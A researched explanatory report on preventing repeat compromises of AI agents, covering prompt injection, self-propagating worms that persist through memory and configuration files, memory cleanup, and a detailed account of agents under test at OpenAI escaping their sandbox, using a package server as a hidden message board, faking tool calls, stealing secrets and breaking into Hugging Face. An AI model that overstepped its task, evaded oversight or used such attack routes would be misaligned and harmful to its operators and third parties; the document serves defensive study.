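# Preventing repeat compromises of AI agents: how defences are updated and shared after an attack

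## What counts as a large-scale compromise of AI agents, and what counts as a recurrence?

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained to predict the next piece of text) that acts through tools, usually with credentials and some stored memory. A chatbot can explain an invoice, but an agent can also find it in the inbox, pay it and file the receipt. An agent is compromised when it, or a system it can reach, does something its operator has not authorised. Many agents run on the same models, install the same add-ons and exchange messages, so one successful attack can reach thousands of them. Cleaning up one agent does not protect the others, and it may not protect that agent against a reworded version of the attack. The usual remedy is hardening, which means making a lasting change to a model, its permissions or its surroundings so that an attack is harder, though its value depends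 on how the attacker responds.

### The parts of an agent

A company might put an agent in charge of its purchasing inbox. The developer gives the model standing instructions (sort supplier mail, match invoices to orders, ask a person before paying), and employees add their own requests. Tools let the agent read mail, send mail and search the contract archive. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out with the agent's credentials, which are the keys and tokens that the mail server and the archive accept as proof of identity. The agent's memory is text that the software saves in one session and gives the model in a later one, such as a note that a certain supplier always invoices in euros.

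The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, describes much the same components and adds that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task. The agencies warn that every component gives an attacker another way in. Persistent state, which is whatever outlasts a session and shapes later behaviour, is the important category for cleaning up after an attack. It includes memory, credentials, configuration files and installed skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent instructions or code for a task.

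### Why a model follows text it should only read

Before the model produces any output, the software combines the developer's instructions, the employee's request, the saved notes and the incoming mail into one long text. Suppose an outsider sends the purchasing inbox an invoice with instructions in pale type at the bottom for any AI assistant handling the message to forward the current supplier contracts to an outside address and save a note that the address belongs to the company's auditor. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent processes those instructions along with everything else, forwards the contracts and saves the note.

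This is a prompt injection, text written to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions. Security people call this form indirect because the attacker has no access to the agent and only places the text where the agent will read it.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whether the operator or an attacker wrote it. Telephone networks once had a similar defect, according to Schneier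 on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Switches took commands over the same line that carried voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the handset, until AT&T redesigned the switch and moved the commands to a separate channel.

Developers can partly defend against injection by marking the email as data, or by training the model to rank the operator's instructions above anything inside it. David C accepts that such techniques make injection harder, but objects that they try to add a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers would do better to limit what a confused model can do. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, agree, relying partly on him. They trace the weakness to the point where the software joins all the text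 into one stream, after which the model cannot reliably tell which words carry the operator's authority. If they are right, no single patch will end prompt injection, and operators should expect some attacks to come back in another form.

### How one attack reaches many agents

A compromise is large-scale when a single attack reaches many agents, or the systems of many organisations, without separate effort for each. There is no fixed threshold for the number affected. How the attack spreads matters more, because that determines who can stop it.

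An attacker can poison a component that many agents share, such as a skill, a software package, or the written description a model reads when deciding whether to use a tool. Agents and their users often fetch these components from a registry, a public store of skills, packages or models, as they did with the malicious skills on ClawHub. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources, extracted 284 distinct attacks and sorted them by mechanism, placing 51 in the class of skills and supply-chain components. Inspection before installation catches only some of these attacks, because a skill can change after review or keep its harmful behaviour in a remote service that the scanner doesn't examine.

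An infected agent can also pass the attack on. If the line in the invoice makes the purchasing agent copy it into outgoing mail, the suppliers' agents read it next, and the injection has become a worm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that a compromise can also spread from one agent to another that fully trusts it. Shared permissions can have a similar effect. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), which summarises work by the security firm Zenity Labs, reports that one injected agent on Amazon's platform for business agents could reach every other agent in the same account and region, because the default role gave it access to all of them. Truong-Le and colleagues count 18 attacks that depend on this kind of spread between agents.

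The remaining route is a shared weakness, which needs no contact between agents. Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds wording that works against one can send it to ten thousand inboxes. Flaws in the product around a model have a similar reach. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the firm Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could trigger built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including one that reads the user's Gmail. Claude for Chrome's own code did not check whether a click came from a person, so the flaw came with the product. Prompt injection, the class of attack that most often exploits a shared model, accounts for 57 of the 284 attacks in the review.

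Those counts measure what people have written up, as Truong-Le and colleagues caution, so they are weak evidence of how often each route succeeds in practice. The routes differ more clearly in who can fix them. A registry can withdraw a poisoned skill, and an operator can cut the links between its own agents or narrow their roles. A weakness in a model is for the company that trained it to fix, and everyone downstream has to work around it in the meantime.

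### Agents that nobody hijacked

All the cases so far involve an outsider, but agents can also disable safeguards or intrude on systems while pursuing the task their operator gave them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates to avoid reboots. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists "rogue agentic AI" as a separate incident type alongside prompt injection, though its example is a mild one in which an agent closes a curtain because the user said thanks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers the most extreme case, a planning scenario in which systems work against their containment, and warns that such agents may start up again as the people in charge relax the restrictions.

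When no one has hijacked the agent, defenders have no malicious email to block and no attacker's address to circulate, and the cause may lie in the agent's goal, training or permissions. Much of the work is still the same as after a hijacking. Someone has to revoke the credentials, find out what the agent changed and decide when it may run again, as in the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The definition of compromise covers incidents with or without a hijacker because it depends on what the operator authorised, regardless of who gave the order.

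### Re-entry, repeat and variant

In the purchasing inbox example, the company discovers the leak, deletes the email, blocks the sender, adds a filter for the offending sentence and restarts the agent. A recurrence is a further compromise after a fix like this one, and it can happen in three ways.

On Friday an employee asks the agent to send the quarterly figures to the auditor. The agent looks up the auditor in its memory, finds the attacker's address and sends the figures there. No new email has arrived, so the filter has nothing to catch. This is re-entry, in which an attacker compromises the same system again through something the clean-up left behind. Preventing it requires cleaning persistent state, which restarting the agent or even replacing its model does not do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about hidden compromises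 generally, and recommends that responders rebuild each changeable part of the system from a protected copy known to be good. Delays like the one in this example are common. Of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 31 take effect only when the agent later recalls the poisoned item.

Deleting the note may not be enough either. The agent may since have drawn up a contact list for the finance department and copied the false auditor into it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats blocking an event, repairing the object that caused it and repairing that object's descendants as separate outcomes. The contact list is a descendant of the note, so a high block rate doesn't show whether the team found the list.

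A repeat is a simpler case, in which the same attack succeeds against another system that lacks the fix. For example, the attacker sends the same email, word for word, to another firm whose agent has no filter. Cleaning the first company's agent, however thoroughly, would not prevent this. The second firm needs the fix before the email arrives, which is a problem of distribution. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a service provider with many customers can use what it learns from an incident at one customer to protect the rest.

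A variant is a changed form of the attack that gets past the fix. The attacker rewrites the sentence, or moves it into a calendar invitation, and the purchasing agent forwards the contracts again. David C warns against filters for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways. A better remedy restricts the agent's actions. If the software refuses to send contracts to addresses outside an approved list until a person consents, the wording of the next email matters much less. The list must be stored where the agent cannot edit it, or a false note about an auditor would defeat this fix too.

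Whether something is a variant therefore depends on the fix as much as on the attack. The reworded email is a variant for a company that filters phrases, but for one that restricts outgoing mail it is the old attack and it fails. Truong-Le and colleagues, who had to decide what counts as one attack, ruled that a difference in wording alone does not make a new one. Defenders who count each rewording as new can mislead themselves about how many attacks they have found. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of recorded injections may contain the same attack many times.

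### The incident cycle, and where agents strain it

Security teams already have a routine for handling incidents. They detect an incident, contain it, remove its causes, restore the systems and learn from what happened. Nelson and colleagues give the standard account, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They define containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and eradication as eliminating the attacker's entry points and footholds, for instance by deleting malware and disabling breached accounts. Recovery returns systems to normal operation and confirms that they work. The same routine applies to agents, but several steps become harder.

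Detection suffers most. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *When the Playbook Breaks* that when an attacker talks a customer chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network records an ordinary successful request, and there may be no malware or stolen password. Rules that match known attack strings are a useful first line of defence, but an attacker can phrase a natural-language attack in a practically unlimited number of ways. Meghnagi and colleagues would therefore add classifiers that assess intent and monitoring for unusual behaviour, such as a strange sequence of tool calls.

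A compromised agent may also have used only the permissions it was given. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Nobody at the company authorised the payments, but the logs show a trusted agent doing what its account allows, so an investigator who looks only for broken access rules will find none.

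Evidence therefore lies in places that older procedures do not cover. Meghnagi and colleagues want organisations to keep, at a minimum, the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls, the queries to document stores and the identity behind each interaction. The same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so investigators cannot count on reproducing an event and have to reconstruct it from these records. Because the records are full of personal and confidential data, organisations need to control access strictly and limit how long they keep them.

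Containment used to mean isolating a machine or disabling an account, but an agent that many employees rely on is harder to switch off. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to revoke its access to a single connected service within minutes. *SoK* (2026), a review of the ways to attack agents, also lists revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic and freezing queued tasks as containment steps. Resetting the agent's memory, which the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, is also sensible, but the memory is evidence, so responders should copy it first.

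Nelson and colleagues want responders to check restored systems for indicators of compromise (concrete traces such as a file hash, address or account name) and to fix the root cause before the systems go back into use. The check is less reliable for agents, because an attack may work only some of the time. If nothing happens when responders send the malicious invoice to the repaired agent once, that is weak evidence that the repair worked. A repair such as a new instruction or a retrained model may also change behaviour in unrelated tasks, so Meghnagi and colleagues insist on rerunning a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks after every fix. Research has concentrated on preventing and detecting attacks. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 247 aim to prevent attacks, 141 to detect them, 14 to repair a compromised state and 2 to support recovery after an incident.

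Nelson and colleagues recall that when the earlier edition of the NIST guidance was written, responders usually finished within a day or two and reviewed the incident afterwards. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they advise sharing lessons as soon as anyone identifies them. *AIR* (2026) goes much further and builds the whole cycle into the agent's own operation. After each step, the system checks whether the last action has caused an incident. If so, it stops the harm, restores the environment, abandons the task and has the agent derive a rule. The system then uses that rule to check plans for later tasks for actions likely to lead to the same type of incident.

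## Why did the first fixes fail in the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion?

The best-documented case of a failed fix comes from OpenAI's research systems. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders discovered that AI agents under test had taken over an internal server. They repaired and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Within a day, agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw, and by 11 July they had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

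The agents broke out while trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, not because an outsider had hijacked them. The case is still relevant to preventing repeat compromises, because the responders closed the route they had found and the agents tried others until one worked. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds, does the same.

The intrusion is unusually well documented, but almost all the evidence on why the first fixes failed comes from OpenAI. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, a month after the victim published its own account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts at OpenAI's offices on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood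 Research, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's fixes.

### The first compromise and the repair

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents needed to install software packages, so they had access to Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which could fetch packages from the internet.

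The problem began during training, weeks before the ExploitGym compromise. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't need to hack it because OpenAI had given them shared credentials. On 26 May agents also got Artifactory to send internet requests for them. Around that time an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

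On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They created accounts and later installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

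The activity continued for another week, until its volume brought the server down late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found the unauthorised accounts and plugins. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and the new server blocked the vulnerable token routes and accepted fewer kinds of request. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed that afternoon, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

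### From the restart to Hugging Face

Agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after it came online. By that evening they also had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on this board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with reduced safeguards.

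Agents used the board to build on each other's findings. On 10 July an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face user credentials it had found in a public dataset. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's software return secrets from the machine processing it. Other agents copied the technique, and that afternoon one of them used a second flaw to run commands on a production server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrative access across several clusters of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

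Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity by Artifactory accounts reached OpenAI's responders at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets store. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stashed in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while cleaning up its own intrusion, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

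### What the repairs closed and left open

There were four separate things to fix. The first was a flaw, meaning a mistake in software. The second was an access path, a route that the network's design leaves open whichever flaw an agent exploits to use it. The third was the agents' channel for communicating, and the fourth was their tendency, learned in training, to look for such things. The July repairs closed the known flaw and narrowed the access path. They also wiped the channel by accident, but they did not change the learned tendency.

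Blocking the token routes and withdrawing the shared credential closed the June method of becoming an administrator, and that fix seems to have held. On 9 July agents obtained ordinary tokens from another part of the server but could not turn them into administrator rights. On 13 July they gained those rights through an unrelated flaw in how Artifactory handled one type of package, which let them steal the key the server uses to sign access tokens. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes of a later version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. Because the product still had so many undiscovered flaws, patching one delayed the agents by only a few days.

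The access path ran from the sandbox through Artifactory to the internet. Restricting the requests that agents could make blocked some ways of using this path, as the failed attempts of 6 July suggest, but the path remained because the agents still needed packages. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

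Rebuilding the server removed the rogue accounts and plugins. It also cleared the message board, but only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered, so nobody tried to stop agents from making another. Withdrawing the credential would not have stopped them either, because the new server let agents create folders without logging in. Wijk and colleagues explain that the permissions needed to install packages were enough to make a board, and that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another. Fixing a particular bug would therefore have left the channel open. Closing it would have required giving each agent its own server or no server at all.

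The learned behaviour is harder to trace, but OpenAI's review of its training records gives some idea. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and earned a full reward. Over one of the training runs behind the model, agents did this kind of probing more often and also shared data with each other more often through unauthorised channels. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the later conduct. That seems fair, because a rising rate in one training run does not prove what caused the break-in.

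The restart also gave agents the same 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI at first described the intrusion as an attempt to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They didn't submit them because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the flags would have passed.

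A further compromise on 19 July had a different cause. Agents running on another internal model found the stolen signing key, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read. They used these to make themselves administrators again, without needing a new flaw. The return to the internet on 8 July was a variant, because a changed method got past the fix. The 19 July compromise looks more like re-entry, except that OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft and so had done no clean-up. Replacing the stolen key, which is part of cleaning persistent state, would have blocked this attempt.

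### Reading 17,600 actions, and the models that refused to help

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from the agents' logs and its own. The agents had taken over an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal and used it as an outside base. Hugging Face's team copied some of their logs from it while driving them out. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a total of about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters. The investigators matched these to commands and to their own platform's logs. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions by the count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the malicious code arrived encrypted and cut into pieces, so it took extra work to read.

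Hugging Face's team first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models over the internet. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The team estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

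Wijk and colleagues had the same problem while working inside OpenAI, using its model with its permission. Cyber classifiers interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them access without these filters, and they call that access crucial to their work. Hugging Face's status as an unvetted customer therefore does not fully explain the refusals.

One remedy is to vet defenders in advance, and OpenAI (2026) has since added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work. The security training organisation SANS doubts that this is enough: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Hugging Face likewise advises defenders to set up a capable model on their own machines before an incident, but adds that it is not arguing against safety filters on commercial models. Both points seem right. A filter that let through anyone claiming to investigate an attack would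 also let through attackers who made the same claim, and with a local model, responders don't have to persuade anyone to give them access during an attack.

A model that agrees to help can still make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues found errors by their analysis agents that had gone unnoticed for some time. These agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one did not say clearly that a code change submitted under a harmless description was malicious. Hugging Face's logs were also hard to read because, according to SANS, they were full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled real attack tools. If the analysis misses a stolen credential, responders may not revoke it, and the attacker can use it to get back in.

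Hugging Face closed the two routes by which datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Hugging Face's detection system had connected the signals without alerting the on-call team. It is hard to judge how well these repairs would withstand a second attempt, because many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July and OpenAI shut the evaluation down a week later.

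### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI's plan covers infrastructure security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The infrastructure part deals with the access path. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment after 20 July. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and confines them to stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls. The design allows for an unknown flaw in any single component. That makes it a better response to what happened on 8 July than more patches, which would have required someone to find the flaw first.

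The new monitoring is meant to address the hidden channel and the late detection. Chain-of-thought monitors check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

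OpenAI says that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with this incident in mind. The method also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. These agents did so freely, even while developing ways to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. They saw little sign that the agents were trying to disguise their reasoning, though a model that learned to do this would be harder to catch.

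The alignment part addresses the learned behaviour. OpenAI is changing its training so that it rewards models for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping, and teaches them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. It will also set thresholds at which staff must step in during training. The measurements so far are of a simpler remedy, which is to give models the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get. This reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they do not show what the new training will achieve.

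OpenAI's changes to incident response are the most relevant to the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. The company is defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

### A failure of security, alignment or response?

Security engineers tend to find the case familiar. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames a sandbox not designed for hostile code, in which every agent could reach one shared component with network access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws similar, long-established lessons about isolating code and limiting credentials. Hugging Face partly agrees, in a passage that Willison quotes: "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." This reading explains well why a second flaw led to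 the same place as the first, but it explains less about why agents that OpenAI had asked to exploit one program went looking for the flaw at all.

The intrusion can also be read as an alignment failure. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then did it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Others refused, and one called the activity on the board "clearly unethical", so the behaviour was not inevitable even among agents of this kind. Better training might have prevented the whole incident, but it could hardly have been the fix on 6 July, because OpenAI got its evaluations running again in two days, which is too little time to retrain a model.

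The most persuasive explanation is that the first fixes failed because of poor incident response. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them should have led to an earlier response. An internal team had seen the message board in late May, and responders saw it again on 27 June, but the people leading the July response did not know about it. They repaired the compromise they could see, a server with rogue administrators, and sent the agents back to a new server of the same kind.

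Better communication alone might not have been enough, since the responders of 27 June knew about the board and still let the run continue. They also needed a rule that such behaviour stops a run, and someone with the authority to keep it stopped until the team understood what the agents had been doing. Stopping the run would have delayed OpenAI's research, but the intrusion caused a longer delay. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

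## What has to be cleaned before compromised agents are restarted?

Restarting an agent does not undo anything it has already written, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out. An attack can therefore resume as soon as the agent's software reloads a file that the attacker altered. A clean agent can also be reinfected by another agent that is still compromised. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents similarly regained administrator access with a stolen signing key that nobody had replaced.

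A carrier is anything that can bring an attack back after a restart. The main ones are memory, configuration files that load at start-up, installed skills, scheduled jobs, shared documents and message stores, and stolen credentials.

### Two worms that survive a restart

OpenClaw is an open-source framework with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026 that connects a model to files, tools and messaging apps. Each OpenClaw agent keeps its operating instructions in a text file called AGENTS.md, which the framework loads at the start of every session without checking who wrote it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm that exploits this, described in *AgentWorm* (also published as *ClawWorm*). An infected agent persuades another to add the attacker's instructions to its own AGENTS.md. The second agent then follows those instructions every time it starts and passes them on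 in its chat channels.

The team tested three routes of infection (a web page, a skill and a direct message) with three harmful payloads and five models in 2,250 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the instructions reached the file, ran after a restart and then appeared in a routine message. Attacks succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through skills succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

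In a separate persistence test, the team restarted infected agents five times each. The instructions were still in the file in all 90 trials. The agents ran them again after 78% to 90% of restarts on average, depending on the route, so an agent that behaves normally after one restart may still be infected.

Blocking the agent's shell commands stopped the payloads completely, but agents still wrote the instructions to the file in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. An operator who watched only for harmful commands would think these agents were uncompromised. Running the tools in a sandbox that discards file changes at the end of the session stopped the worm entirely. But a sandbox cannot remove instructions that are already in the real file, so operators would have to clean that file first. None of the 50 backed-up or active configurations that the team found on GitHub had the sandbox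 switched on.

An adapted version of the worm also succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework, compared with 91% for the comparable skill attack on OpenClaw with the same model. The rate was lower because Hermes scans skills for suspicious commands and loads their full text only when an agent needs it.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied three frameworks, which they keep anonymous while the developers work on fixes. Their analysis tool searched the source code for places where saved text returns to the model, and found 31. In 26 of these, the text arrives in the user's prompt, where models were more likely to follow it than in the system prompt. Task lists that the framework checks on a schedule were especially dangerous, because the agent reads them without anyone asking it to. The attack spread through a chain of three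 agents on each framework, and through another chain that crossed between frameworks.

Both studies used isolated test systems, with no people to notice an odd request. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but these are small, old models. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that stronger Claude models largely resist self-propagating instructions, as if their prompt always included a warning about such instructions. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to newer models. The persistence finding should stay relevant for longer, because the framework loads the altered file regardless of which model is used.

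### Finding the carriers

Responders can find altered configuration files by comparing them with a protected copy from before the attack, and clean them by restoring that copy. They also have to check files outside the agent's own folder. Microsoft describes a worm that spread through more than 400 packages on npm, a registry for JavaScript code. The worm used stolen GitHub credentials to add files to the settings folders that Claude and the Visual Studio Code editor read in a code repository. Using either program later could restart the malware after the original installation had finished, so responders need to check every branch of the affected repositories.

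Removing a malicious skill may not be enough if agents write their own skills. *EVOMAL* (2026) tested coding agents that store and reuse such skills, and withdrew the attacker's skill after the first round. The infection rate still rose to 68% with the model Qwen3, because agents had copied the harmful part into new skills that other agents could find. Results varied sharply between models. A sensible precaution after such an attack is to disable every skill that agents have written since the first infection until someone has reviewed it.

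A scheduled job can restart a compromised agent within minutes of a shutdown. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports two runs in which an agent set up its copy to restart after being stopped, once through the machine's service manager and once through a scheduled task. The experimenters had not designed the worm to do this. Responders should inspect the host machine's jobs as well as the agent's own task list, and disable any unfamiliar ones before killing the process.

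Shared documents, mailboxes and chat channels are harder to search because the attack's wording may have changed. Zhang and colleagues saw the text of their direct-message attack change as each agent rewrote it for the next. Searching by author and date is more reliable than searching for the original wording, and responders can then quarantine everything that infected agents posted after the first infection.

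An attacker can use a stolen credential from elsewhere, which may leave no trace on the agent. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend asking what the compromised session could have reached, as well as what the attacker is known to have done. Responders can then list the credentials to replace, including some with no logged use by the attacker.

### Cleaning memory without wiping it

Deleting an agent's whole memory is the surest way to clean it. But the purchasing agent would also lose supplier preferences, agreed invoice formats and anything else it had learned, and employees would have to teach it again.

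Telling an agent to ignore a bad memory entry isn't enough. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes agents that relapse after such a correction because the entry is still in storage and a later task retrieves it. Marking the entry as invalid can fail too. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems pairs of company policies, one revoked and one current. In the configurations tested, two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The study tested outdated rules, not attacks, but a poisoned entry only marked as revoked could return in the same way.

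Deletion works much better when responders know what to delete. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the poisoned record and running the task again restored normal behaviour in over 90% of cases at each of three difficulty levels. Finding the record can be hard, because agents rewrite their memories. *Zombie Agents* (2026) points out that once an agent has saved malicious text as a memory, it later reads that text from a source it trusts, and the text gets past filters for injected instructions.

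Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents can clean their own memories in *MemSecBench*. They poisoned agents in 24 combinations of framework, memory system and model, then gave each a general clean-up request that did not identify the bad entry. The agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases, but they also kept all the useful memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1% of cases. Success depended heavily on the combination. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, agents did both in 93% of cases on the OpenClaw framework and 24% on Hermes. Operators therefore need to test their own setups, because a good result with the same model in another setup may not carry over.

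Provenance records reduce the damage by showing where each memory came from. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), each record includes the agent that wrote the entry, the connection it used, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. Responders can use these records to isolate everything a compromised agent wrote and leave the rest alone.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a memory store that contained 30 poisoned entries. Each method's score was the harmonic mean of the share of poison removed and the share of useful memory kept, multiplied by a measure of how well the store resisted the poison's return. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Scanning for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because plausible false facts do not look like attacks. Munirathinam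 designed both the benchmark and the memory format that did well on it, so an independent test would be useful.

Provenance is also less useful when a malicious instruction sits inside an otherwise true note from a trusted source, because deleting the note also deletes the true part. Every automatic method except wiping failed on such entries, and Munirathinam sends them to a person for review. Provenance records must also trace copied information back to its original source. When the purchasing agent adds the false auditor to a contact list, a label that traces the address to the invoice would expose it, but naming only the agent as author would make the list look safe.

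*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing the source. It probes the memory to expose suspicious entries, weakens them over time and reinforces the harmless ones. Groups of agents using it completed 92.96% of their tasks while receiving malicious information. Gradual weakening seems better suited to an agent that must keep working than to a clean-up before a restart, because responders can leave out suspicious entries before they restart the agent.

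### Stopping re-entry while the agent runs

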